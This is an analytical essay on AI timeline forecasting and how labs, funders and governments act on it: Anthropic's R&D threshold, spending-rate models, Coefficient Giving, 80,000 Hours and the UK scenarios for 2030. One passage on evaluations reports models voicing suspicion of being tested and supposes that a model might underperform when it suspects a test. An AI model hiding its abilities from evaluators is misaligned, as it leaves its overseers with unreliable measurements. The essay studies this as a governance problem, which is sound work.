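Four months later, Anthropic crossed the threshold. On 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 still described that model's effect on research speed as in line with current trends. On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the early-warning threshold, though METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. On 9 November, Anthropic published the system card for Mythos 5.2, which judged, with some uncertainty, that this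 model did not meet the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors the next day that the company had met it, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

Those two judgements are compatible, but the second is shaky. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi points to an estimate that progress was running at 1.88 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.62 to 2.28. When analysts refitted the model 100 times, 32 of the results were 2 or higher. It was therefore not possible to tell from these measurements whether Anthropic was above or below a threshold of exactly 2.

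Forecasters had also expected a smaller speedup. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic warned investors that it had in the past failed to identify significant accelerations until after they happened, and might do so again. Including expectations in the trigger is a sensible response, because a company that waited to observe doubled progress would start late.

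Anthropic had one of its planned responses to this threshold ready in time. The plan calls for an internal team that is better at finding ways around the company's safeguards than all the outsiders who earn rewards for doing so through its bug bounty programme. In February, Anthropic set a target date of 1 January 2027 for a version of this goal covering chemical and biological weapons. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives the completion date as 6 October 2026, five weeks before the company declared the threshold met. The work would have been more than seven weeks late if it had taken until the target date. Anthropic had expressed only moderate confidence in reaching the goal at all.

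Anthropic then delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), no incident had prompted the delay, and Amodei said the company would extend it if it was not satisfied by January. Such a delay postpones the danger instead of speeding up the response. It gives every safety project at least six more weeks, including those that more money could not speed up, but it postpones only the danger from Anthropic's own models.

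### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the European code

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar frameworks, which both companies revise often. The details here date from 2023 to 2025.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests at every doubling of effective compute. It graded risks as low, medium, high or critical, but OpenAI dropped the two lower levels in April 2025. A model with high capability needs safeguards before release, and one with critical capability needs them during development too. OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so its commitments, like Anthropic's, partly depend on competitors.

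In June 2025, OpenAI announced that it expected its coming models to reach its high threshold for biological capability, and it used this forecast to prepare. A month later it applied the corresponding safeguards to its ChatGPT agent, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Treating an uncertain case as if the model had crossed the threshold is another way to build in a margin. It protects against tests that miss an ability, but it can lead a developer to apply safeguards that a model doesn't need.

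Google DeepMind uses a separate alert threshold, which comes closest to the trigger in the formula. Its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 defined critical capability levels and called for early-warning tests with a buffer large enough to cover the gap between test rounds. The company aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further training. In 2025 its Gemini 2.5 Pro model passed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks without reaching the critical level. The company thought a revised model might reach that level within months, so it sped up work on safeguards. Later that year it extended its safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses of its models and added a critical level for harmful manipulation.

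The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explicitly includes forecasting in this process. Developers can use the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and all three companies have signed it. Under the code, developers of the most capable models divide each serious risk into tiers and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their existing models have reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and draw on surveys and combined forecasts. They must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. The code also calls for a safety margin to allow for weak tests and for improvements made to a model after testing.

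A regulator can compare such a forecast with the time the next safeguards will take to build, to see whether the developer has started early enough. The regulator needs probabilities to work out the chance that the safeguards will be late, but the code lets developers give a range of dates without them. Developers need only publish summaries of their frameworks, and only where this helps to assess or reduce the risk, so outsiders may never be able to score the estimates.

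### The biology threshold and sudden jumps

The formula assumes that the indicator rises smoothly, which may not hold for Anthropic's biology thresholds. The company treats its strongest models as having reached the lower threshold, at which a model could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. A model reaches the higher threshold if a well-funded team trying to make a new weapon could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists in the world whose expertise the team would otherwise need.

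In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold. During testing, expert teams worked with the model for 16 hours on scenarios about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and rare earths. In each scenario, at least 13 of the 16 participants thought they could not have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

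Mowshowitz agrees with the judgement but isn't convinced that this method will predict a sudden jump. He expects that somebody will eventually find a way around the models' characteristic failures, and he asks what result would have made Anthropic decide differently. The question matters because without a stated danger level, nobody can say how far away the danger is or where a trigger should be, even knowing that the estimate of working days saved rose by almost 80% from one model to the next.

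A model's ability to complete a weapons project could jump because every step has to work. If a project has five steps, and a model succeeds 90% of the time at four of them but 5% of the time at the fifth, its chance of completing the whole project is about 3%. A new technique that raises the fifth step to 90% would raise that chance to about 59%. Tracking each step would show a developer before the jump that four of the five were already in place, which tracking only completed projects would miss.

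The LessWrong post *do ai biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes triggers based on partial evidence. If there is only a final threshold, one missing ability is a reason to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it. Fixing intermediate levels in advance makes the abilities the model does have a reason to step up precautions, and the developer has to justify not doing so. For instance, Mythos 5.2 would have passed a level set at ten working days saved, but Opus 5.5 would not. OpenAI did the opposite when it dropped its medium level. Intermediate levels would still require judgement, and they would cause more false alarms, because some models would remain unable to do the missing step for years.

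A planner can also allow for sudden jumps in the indicator. If one new model could quadruple it overnight, the developer has to divide the trigger by four as well, which lowers the 20 hours in the hacking example to 5. Choosing the size of the jump is difficult. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists sudden changes with scale as a limitation of its analysis of misaligned models, but a developer needs a specific number to set a trigger.

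A model's suspicion that it is being tested may also affect its score. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were more likely to voice this suspicion than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the models' behaviour outside tests harder to predict. If a model performs worse when it suspects a test, its true ability could already be past a trigger that its measured score hasn't reached.

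### Whether triggers should be automatic

Sarma and colleagues, in their review for RAND, want decision-makers to set explicit triggers, but only for reassessing their plans. For example, they say planners should revise the assumptions behind their longer timelines if AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks by themselves, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research.

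By November 2026, both triggers had arguably been met or were close to being met. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 solved a clear majority of an internal set of research tasks representing about a month of academic work. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems. But somebody who preferred not to revise a plan could dispute both triggers, because research tasks aren't software projects and writing code is only part of research.

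Such disputes are one reason Sarma and colleagues oppose "trip wires" that would start a response automatically. AI has already passed professional examinations, mastered tests that were supposed to stay hard for years and spread to the public very quickly, but none of these milestones alone changed policy dramatically. They conclude that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people argue about what a result means when it arrives, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. They would instead use indicators to organise regular assessment and give people a shared vocabulary.

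The history of ignored milestones is weak evidence against binding triggers, because hardly anyone had promised to act if AI passed a bar exam. It shows that striking results don't lead to action by themselves, which is a reason to decide on the action beforehand. Anthropic's experience is better evidence for RAND's objection, because the company had specified a response if an AI model became able to survive without human help, and later decided that the response was unnecessary.

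Anthropic's experience also shows that a company may rewrite a promise it had presented as binding. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the 2026 rewrite broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, is more favourable. It considers honesty about constraints better than leaving commitments in place that the company won't follow, but warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points can be right. Outsiders can't plan much around a promise that a company can rewrite when it becomes hard to keep, and a law or contract would be harder to rewrite.

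Reassessment may also use up time needed to respond. If officials spend three months deciding what a crossed trigger means, the lead time in the hacking example grows from 12 months to 15, and the trigger has to drop from 20 hours to 12. The review would also take place when delay would hurt the company most. Amodei called even six weeks "very substantial" in the race between developers.

A plan can automatically start extra tests, equipment orders and the first months of a security project at a low trigger, because they waste little if the alarm is false. Stopping a training run or withdrawing a product would waste far more, so a quick review is worth the time, provided the planners have set its deadline in advance. Anthropic already has one automatic measure that wastes little. Any newly trained model that advances the frontier has to wait 14 days before the company uses it for research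 on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, with a qualified agency able to extend the wait.

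## How funders spread money and effort across possible dates

A charitable funder has to decide how fast to spend, because money it still holds when advanced AI arrives may do no good. It also has to divide its grants between work that produces results within months, such as testing the latest models, and work that takes many years, such as training new researchers. Both decisions depend on which arrival dates it considers likely.

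### Spending now or saving

A hypothetical foundation has $100 million to spend on AI safety over two five-year periods. Money saved for the second period grows by half, a return of about 8.5% a year. But AI may arrive at the end of the first period, which would make any savings useless. The benefit in each period is the square root of the amount spent, so four times the money does only twice as much good.

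If the foundation spends x million dollars in the first period, and the chance of early arrival is p, its expected benefit is:

√x + (1 − p) × √(1.5 × (100 − x))

The foundation gets the first part no matter when AI arrives, but the second part only if AI arrives late. The total is highest when x = 100 ÷ (1 + 1.5 × (1 − p)²).

| Chance of early arrival | Best amount to spend in the first period |
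|---|---|
| 0% | $40 million |
| 10% | $45 million |
| 30% | $58 million |
| 50% | $73 million |
| 80% | $94 million |

Without diminishing returns, the foundation would save everything if the chance of early arrival were below one-third and spend everything if it were above. Diminishing returns make the best split between saving and spending change gradually with that chance, and they limit the loss from small forecasting errors. A foundation that plans for a 30% chance when the true figure is 50% loses about 1% of the possible benefit. If it plans for 10% and the true figure is 80%, it loses 17%.

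Savings might still be useful after an early arrival. In Forethought's podcast episode *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor discuss why donors might want to buy AI labour during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. If savings kept 40% of their value after an early arrival, a foundation that put the chance of early arrival at 50% should spend $58 million in the first period instead of $73 million.

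Other donors can change the answer even more. If the chance of early arrival is 30% and the foundation knows that somebody else will put $100 million into the same work in the second period, it should spend $96 million of its own money in the first period, up from $58 million. Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, made this argument in December 2025 about the donations he expected from Anthropic's staff. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that the company's seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their wealth, or about $37.8 billion at the February 2026 valuation.

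### A model of the best spending rate

Cook and Corlouer (2022) built a much fuller model in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*. They treated all the money set aside for AI risk as belonging to one funder, who wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. Each year the funder saves some money and spends the rest on research or on influence over AI developers, for example through policy work or personal connections.

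Research and influence build up with spending, but returns diminish steeply. Doubling a year's research budget increases that year's progress by 23%, and doubling the influence budget adds 15%. Influence also fades, with a half-life of about 2.8 years, because the developers that the funder has ties to may fall behind others. It gets more expensive as other groups compete for it. Research and influence together make up "preparedness". As preparedness grows, the chance of success rises slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again.

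The funder chooses the spending schedule that maximises:

∫ Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−dt) dt

Here p(t) is the probability that AGI arrives at time t, and Q(t) is the chance that it goes well, given how prepared the funder is by then. The last factor is a discount of d = 2% a year, mainly to account for other catastrophes that would make the work pointless. The integral adds up the results over all possible dates. Cook and Corlouer started the funder with $4 billion, which grows at 20% a year at first and at 8.5% in the long run.

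The table gives the average share of its money the funder should have spent each year from 2022 to 2030. Two of the hard cases appear as ranges because the essay gives more than one figure for them.

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

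The main result is that every case in the table has a higher spending rate than the actual one, which was at most 3% a year. Compared with spending a constant 4% a year, the best schedule improved the funder's chance of success by 39% in relative terms with a 2030 median and medium difficulty, but by less than 2% with a 2050 median and a hard problem.

The row for hard problems changes most with the date because of the S-shaped curve. A funder with decades to work on a hard problem does best to save until it can afford to reach the steep part of the curve. If AGI is likely by 2030, the funder doesn't have time to do this.

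### How far to trust the model

The model has about 40 settings, and Cook admits spending as little as five minutes on some. A few matter a lot. Slower growth in the funder's money lowers the best spending rate but still leaves it above the actual rate. A lower discount rate also favours saving, and a commenter on the forum version of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* thought a rate of 2% was far too high.

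Cook and Corlouer think the model's biggest weakness is that it leaves out research that other people pay for. If AGI arrives late and universities and governments have done most of the research by then, the funder's own schedule hardly matters. The model also assumes that spending can't change the date AGI arrives, so it can't account for the main aim of pause campaigners, which is to delay AGI.

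The assumption that leftover money is worthless seems to matter less. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes another model, in which donors also value the money they have left after AGI arrives. It leads to the same general conclusion, that donors should spend faster if AGI will arrive earlier.

Cook and Corlouer's model can include a "fire alarm", a warning shortly before AGI arrives that lets the funder spend much of its remaining money. Cook later agreed with the economist Phil Trammell that this part of the model was flawed, but had not recomputed the results at that point. The figures in the table assume no alarm, so the flaw doesn't affect them.

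The inputs quickly went out of date. Cook put the wider community's wealth at $32.3 billion, but $17 billion of that belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed less than three weeks after the essay came out. The earliest median in the table was eight years away in 2022. A funder who accepts the AI Futures Project's current forecasts expects to have much less time than that, so even the figures in the left-hand column may be too low.

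*How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) uses the model to estimate the value of better timelines, comparing a forecast with a 2027 median and one with a 2039 median. A funder that was nearly certain of the wrong forecast would gain roughly 20% to 40% by switching to the right one and changing its spending to match. If its confidence in either forecast moved by less than 10 percentage points, it would gain almost nothing. The two-period example shows the same pattern.

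### What changed at Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, mostly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has paid for research on AI timelines for years. Ajeya Cotra built the 2020 compute model there, and the organisation commissioned a long list of AI forecasting questions from Arb Research, a consultancy. It also funds Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI.

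Coefficient Giving has been increasing its funding for technical AI safety, security and building up the field. It committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The head of this grantmaking gives two reasons for the increase. Timelines have become shorter, and a wave of new donations may be coming, which organisations need time to hire and plan for before they can use it well.

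The statement attributes the shorter timelines to changes in expert opinion, rapid progress in capabilities, AI agents that write code, the revenue growth of AI companies and the author's daily use of AI. It doesn't mention any forecast that Coefficient Giving commissioned. Such forecasts may have influenced the experts, and Epoch AI's data may have made the progress easier to see, but outsiders can't tell how much. Coefficient Giving has renewed Epoch AI's funding with $68 million over three years, more than double what it gave in the previous four. The renewal suggests that Coefficient Giving finds the work useful, but it doesn't show which decisions the work changed. Since 2025, no funder seems to have published an example of a grant that it made or refused because of a forecast it had paid for.

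The effects of the shorter timelines are better documented. Coefficient Giving cut steps from its approval process. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for a new institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 post by one of its grantmakers, reports that staff now spend more time finding founders for organisations that don't exist yet. This takes far more work per dollar than answering applications, so they had to close an open call for proposals.

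Coefficient Giving also divides its effort by date. In 2025, Claire Zabel started a team to work out what to do if transformative AI arrives within the next few years. The other AI teams specialise by subject and hedge across dates. The organisation hasn't said how it splits its money between the new team and the others. Its head of AI safety grantmaking thinks most of the work is worth doing even if transformative AI arrives late, so a lot of the extra spending may go to actions that are useful whenever it arrives.

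It is hard to say whether $1 billion a year is fast by Cook and Corlouer's standard. Forbes India's *Change agents* put the couple's money in late 2025 at about $21 billion, plus an unstated amount in other charitable funds. It reports that they want to give most of it away as quickly as they can. If they had set aside 15% of the $21 billion for AI, roughly the share Cook assumed in 2022, $1 billion would be about a third of the AI money, near the top of the model's range. If they had set aside half, it would be about 10%.

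Coefficient Giving might spend faster if it had more staff. According to the May post, each grantmaker it doesn't hire usually means that millions of dollars sit in an account for another year. A commenter who has done temporary grantmaking for another fund was sceptical, and named five organisations that could each use another $10 million. The grantmaker replied that some groups want a wider mix of donors, some could use more money but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard, and others are waiting for someone to review them. Cook and Corlouer's model includes diminishing returns but not this wait for review. A funder that plans to spend quickly in a few years has to hire the staff now.

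### Nearcasting

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, proposed "nearcasting" as a way to choose grants without first settling when transformative AI will arrive. Nearcasting means answering strategic questions as if transformative AI were going to arrive in a world much like today's. He was addressing the problem that many actions would help if AI developed in one way and do harm if it developed in another. For instance, slowing down a careful company could give it time to make its AI safe or let a reckless rival overtake it.

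Karnofsky's first nearcast imagines a company called Magma that has good reason to think it can build transformative AI within about a year. Magma trains its models with human feedback on many different tasks, and it can delay a release by 6 to 24 months for safety without a competitor releasing something similar first. The nearcaster asks what Magma should do, what people could do today to help, and how the answers would change if the future turned out differently. For example, if Magma would need outside experts to test its models that year, a funder has a reason to start training them now.

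Karnofsky accepts the objection that people are arguably bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures. He expects any nearcast to look silly in places later, but thinks even a little more clarity is worth having when so much is at stake. Repeating the exercise every few years would also show how the recommended actions change as the world changes, though he doesn't consider this even a "good" way to get feedback.

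A more specific problem is that this nearcast puts transformative AI a year away in a world like today's, which implies a very sudden change. Karnofsky expects the real transition to be more gradual. A funder who relied on the nearcast could therefore prepare too much for one dramatic decision at one company, and too little for the dozens of smaller decisions before it. The Magma case also looks optimistic about how long the company could delay, now that Amodei thinks the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. That doesn't discredit the method, because a new nearcast can start from today's shorter lead.

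### MIRI's move to policy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, was one of the first organisations to work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. MIRI says it began cutting its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021 (MIRI, 2024). In 2023 it changed its priorities to policy, communication and research, with research likely to rank last. Its main policy goal is an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans.

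*MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (Bourgon, 2024) gives two reasons for the change. MIRI thought alignment research was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction, and the public and policymakers had become more willing to discuss the risk after the release of ChatGPT. MIRI's explanation depends on whether AI arrives before alignment research is finished, not on a particular date, though people often describe the change as a response to short timelines. MIRI could have reached the same conclusion with a later date if it had expected the research to take even longer.

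Some readers welcomed the announcement for the same reason, that if alignment work can't go faster, AI development has to go slower. One critic predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would discourage people from doing technical research. Another reader asked how confident MIRI was that a research organisation could influence policy. A shorter timeline may be a good reason for an organisation to abandon a slow plan, but the organisation still needs the skills to carry out the new one.

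### 80,000 Hours' focus on AI

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, has ranked AI as its top problem since 2016 but also covered many others. In March 2025 it decided to put its new effort into helping AGI go well. 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) explains that the organization considered AGI plausible by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier, and saw limited time to influence AGI before laws and norms were in place. It kept its existing articles online and went ahead with a general career guide, but planned little or no new research on careers unrelated to AI.

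As evidence, the forum version of the announcement cited a question about AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus. One reader objected that the question was a poor stand-in for AGI. An AI could satisfy it by passing some tests of coding and general knowledge, assembling a complicated model car and imitating a human. None of these tasks took days or weeks, although AI at the time was much weaker at long tasks than at exams. 80,000 Hours agreed that the question was a mediocre proxy and said it was cited mainly to show how far forecasts had moved. Internally, 80,000 Hours used a definition from Google DeepMind researchers, under which AGI performs at least as well as half of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks.

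The reply is reasonable but limited. Answers to a flawed question can show that forecasters now expect faster progress, as long as the question's conditions stay the same. They don't establish that AGI is plausible by 2030, because an AI might meet those conditions and still be unable to do most people's jobs. 80,000 Hours based its claim about 2030 on a separate analysis of the resources going into AI and the speed of recent progress.

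80,000 Hours planned to look for signs that the strategy was going wrong, but its announcement didn't specify any. A forum user called untanglerfish wanted it to commit publicly to returning to its broader work if AI investment fell below a stated amount, or if models had not passed a stated benchmark by 2030. That commitment would also have reassured people who work on other problems. So far there has been little sign of a reversal. All twelve posts that 80,000 Hours (2026) published in its newsletter from late September to the end of November were about AI.

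### Whether to favour early or late dates

Suppose a funder thinks AI has a 40% chance of arriving before 2030 and is choosing between two projects that cost the same. The quick project helps only if AI arrives before 2030, and the slow one helps only if it doesn't. The slow project is the better choice if the good it would do when it helps is more than two-thirds (40% ÷ 60%) of what the quick one would do when it helps.

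Ord and Karnofsky both give early dates extra attention because the world will be least ready then. Cook and Corlouer add that funders can bet on early arrival only now, and that the bet can make sense even with a median forecast of 2050 if research can't replace influence and influence fades or quickly becomes expensive. But being among the few who are prepared is valuable only if preparation can still change the outcome. On Cook and Corlouer's S-shaped curve, a grant that leaves the funder on the flat part at the bottom achieves almost nothing.

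Work has more time to compound if AGI arrives later. If every researcher trains another every three years, one researcher becomes two after three years and eight after nine. The rest of the field will probably grow too, so those eight may contribute less than they would today. Cook and Corlouer found that a funder who expects AGI soon should save for a late arrival only if success is unlikely now but would become much more likely after a few decades of preparation, other risks are low, and influence either stays affordable or isn't very important.

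The case for prioritizing early dates has weakened for money in general, now that one funder commits over $1 billion a year and others hope to give tens of billions. It is still strong for work that needs scarce founders and experienced staff, because finding them takes time that more money later can't make up for.

Much of funders' wealth depends on AI companies, so if AI progress stalls, the forecast date moves later and the money shrinks at the same time. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, links the next wave of donations to two share listings, and only Anthropic's has happened so far. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose around 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person Chen consulted got an estimate of 10% from Claude and would have guessed higher.

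Another suggested that a crash might not matter much, because funding would be far less useful after one. That may be true of emergency work, but slow research would then have enough time and might have no funding. A funder with $10 billion in AI shares that gives away $1 billion a year would have only two years of grants left after an 80% fall. If it wants to support work that takes years to produce results, it should hold the money for that work outside AI shares.

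## How governments use forecasts and scenarios

Governments usually can't change course as quickly as funders can, because they may have to pass a law or wait for the next budget. Departments that plan separately can also end up assuming different futures. One remedy is a common set of scenarios that every department can test its policies against. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is a well-documented example. The office drew up its first set in 2023 and published it in April 2025. It published the current five scenarios in June 2026, after working with the UK's AI Security Institute and science department.

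### Five British scenarios for 2030

The method starts from critical uncertainties, factors that matter a great deal to the future of AI and are hard to predict. In 2023 the office chose five of them and described two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. The team checked every outcome against every other and threw out the combinations that didn't make sense, leaving 13. Experts then voted for the five they considered most varied and informative.

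For the 2026 set, the office kept most of this framework but rewrote the evidence and the stories. After comments from peer reviewers, it also separated job losses from adoption, because AI can spread widely without replacing many workers. Each scenario now has a score from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
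|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A 5 for distribution means many companies and countries compete at the frontier and anyone can afford their systems. A 5 for displacement means AI mostly replaces workers instead of helping them. Even a 1 for capability means AI is much better than in 2026. The scores are rough. Slow Burn, for example, gets a 3 for distribution in its description but a 2 in an annex.

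As the table shows, scenarios can add to a capability forecast by describing how similar capabilities could lead to different outcomes. In both Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI can do most of what a remote worker does. In Augmented Growth, people still direct and check most of the work, and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, companies automate the jobs and unemployment rises to recession levels. An employment ministry with a perfect forecast of AI capability still wouldn't know which scenario to prepare for.

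Choosing scenarios takes a lot of judgement. The Centre for Future Generations in Brussels built the five scenarios in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) from nine yes-or-no questions, which give 512 combinations. It discarded futures in which the United States and China race for AI supremacy before AI can greatly speed up AI research, because it found them unrealistic. The British team kept a fairly similar future in its Open Frontier scenario, where AI helps with research without fully automating it, but the world has split into American and Chinese spheres and states attack each other's computer systems. The Brussels team also left out futures in which powerful open models lead to no large-scale misuse. It considered these plausible but less relevant to policy. Because the scenarios were selected in this way, the number that end badly does not indicate how likely a bad outcome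 is.

The British office gives no probabilities. A department can still find out where a policy fails, but how much to spend on fixing it remains open.

The scenarios' range of dates may also be too narrow. In Take-Off, the fastest scenario, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. Lifland and colleagues think there is about an even chance of something similar before 2028 if there is no deliberate slowdown. A department could test a policy against all five scenarios without testing it against such an early date. It could cover this case by moving the events of Take-Off to 2027 and asking which preparations would be unfinished.

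The slow scenarios may also be out of date. In both, AI in 2030 is still limited at producing novel insights. But Fist, Khan and colleagues write in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that AI was regularly making breakthroughs in mathematics by August 2026.

### One policy in two scenarios

The office recommends three exercises. In a stress test, officials ask of each scenario what would help or hinder their policy, who would gain or lose, and what they should start, stop or change now. In backcasting, they choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps that lead there. In the third exercise, they add a shock, supposing, for instance, that government safety checks fail because nobody can test a general-purpose AI in every use. The scenarios assume no action by the UK government, so officials can add their own policy and see what it changes.

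Suppose the government plans to retrain office workers who lose their jobs to AI. From 2028, it will offer 100,000 places a year on six-month courses in supervising AI systems. Each place will cost £6,000, funded by income tax. The job-loss figures in the table below are also invented, but the rest of the table follows the two scenarios.

| | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy |
|---|---|---|
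| Office workers who lose their jobs each year | 80,000 | 600,000 |
| Their prospects | Many new jobs, stable unemployment | Half find no new job, and many others take a pay cut |
| Where the new jobs are | Putting AI to work and overseeing it | Manual work, physical presence and human contact |
| Public finances | Real wages grow | Tax from wages falls and welfare spending rises |

The scheme works in the Augmented Growth scenario. Everyone who wants a place can have one, at a total cost of £480 million a year, and the courses lead to jobs that exist. Officials would probably add some training in working without AI, since many workers struggle when the systems fail.

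In the Transformation Economy scenario, 500,000 people a year get no training place. Those who get one learn to oversee AI while companies need fewer and fewer overseers. Trainees who find work may only be taking jobs that other applicants would have got, because training creates few jobs unless employers have vacancies they can't fill. Places for everyone would cost £3.6 billion a year, and income tax revenue would be lower. A tax on AI profits might not fill the gap, because most of the profits go abroad in this scenario.

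The department could keep the scheme but match the courses each year to employers' vacancies, which in the Transformation Economy scenario would mean more places in care and construction. It could also prepare income support for people whom training can't help. If the law takes a year to pass and the payment system another year to build, a department that starts in January 2027 can begin payments in January 2029. Mass layoffs begin suddenly in 2029 in this scenario, so a department that waited for the layoffs before starting would pay nobody until 2031.

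Preparing the income support might cost £50 million and prevent £1 billion of hardship and emergency spending if the layoffs come. Preparing it would then be worthwhile if the chance of such layoffs is above 5%. The chance of Take-Off counts towards that 5%, because half of the displaced workers find no new job in that scenario either. The officials still need a rough estimate of the probability, which the scenarios don't include.

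Governments also need an indicator of which scenario is unfolding. One candidate is the share of laid-off office workers who are back in work within six months. Total unemployment would be a slower indicator, because companies can stop hiring school-leavers and graduates well before they dismiss anyone.

### What departments have done with the scenarios

The Government Office for Science reports that departments across government used the earlier scenarios to stress-test policies and that the scenarios are in regular demand. It doesn't name a policy that changed as a result. A department may well have rewritten a draft policy before anyone outside saw it, but the public evidence shows only that departments used the scenarios.

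The Department of Health and Social Care gives the fullest account of using the scenarios. Its officials assumed AI would be highly capable, because they thought the main question for health care was how the UK would deploy and govern it. They therefore used only the Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios, and extended each one further into the future. They considered how each would affect patients, staff, the health and care systems, and equity. Then they interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and others to find out whether the scenarios were believable and what was missing from them.

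Leaving out the two slow scenarios was probably a mistake. Public attitudes discourage the use of AI in health care in both Slow Burn and Open Frontier. A hospital plan that relies on AI to save staff time could fail under those conditions, and testing it against the department's three scenarios would be less likely to reveal the problem. The published account explains the method in some detail but gives no example of a plan that failed a test.

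The British exercise isn't unique. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, summarise a workshop that Canada's Privy Council Office co-hosted.

### Matching each policy to its evidence

Some policies have to start before anyone knows which scenario is coming true, while others can wait. In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues propose different evidence for security, innovation and labour policy.

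The government should base security measures on what models have been shown to do, whether or not those models have been released. It therefore needs access to unreleased models, and staff who can test them. It also has to judge whether a new ability changes the balance between attackers and defenders, because a model that finds flaws in software can help people fix them too.

A demonstration of AI capabilities can change officials' views quickly. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had unprecedented hacking abilities. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift afterwards among senior Trump administration officials, who had dismissed concerns about AI and national security for months. But work on safeguards that take a long time to put in place still has to start before the demonstration, and Sarma and colleagues use the shorter timelines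 when planning for security.

Support for innovation should continue whatever the timeline, because research programmes and computing centres take years to produce results, and stopping and restarting them is expensive. This argument is convincing for expertise inside government, which is useful whether AI arrives early or late. It is less convincing for a training programme that starts in 2027 and produces its first AI researchers in 2032, if AI can do their work by then.

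Labour policy can respond to observed effects such as layoffs and wage changes, as long as the laws, money and offices are ready beforehand and somebody collects the data. A draft US bill, the Great American AI Act, would require disclosure of AI-related mass layoffs, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that responding to observed effects assumes disruption spread over years. If AI automated a wide range of office work at once, retraining might not help, because there might be no comparable jobs to retrain for.

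The three rules conflict when AI starts to automate AI research. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, held an expert workshop on this in July 2025 and concluded that it could cause major strategic surprise. Suppose a ministry funds a national computing centre, and a company that rents part of it shows that its AI agents can do a month of AI research by themselves. Under the security rule, the ministry should respond at once. Under the innovation rule, it should keep the machines running, because the centre is for AI research. Under the labour rule, it should wait to see whether researchers lose their jobs.

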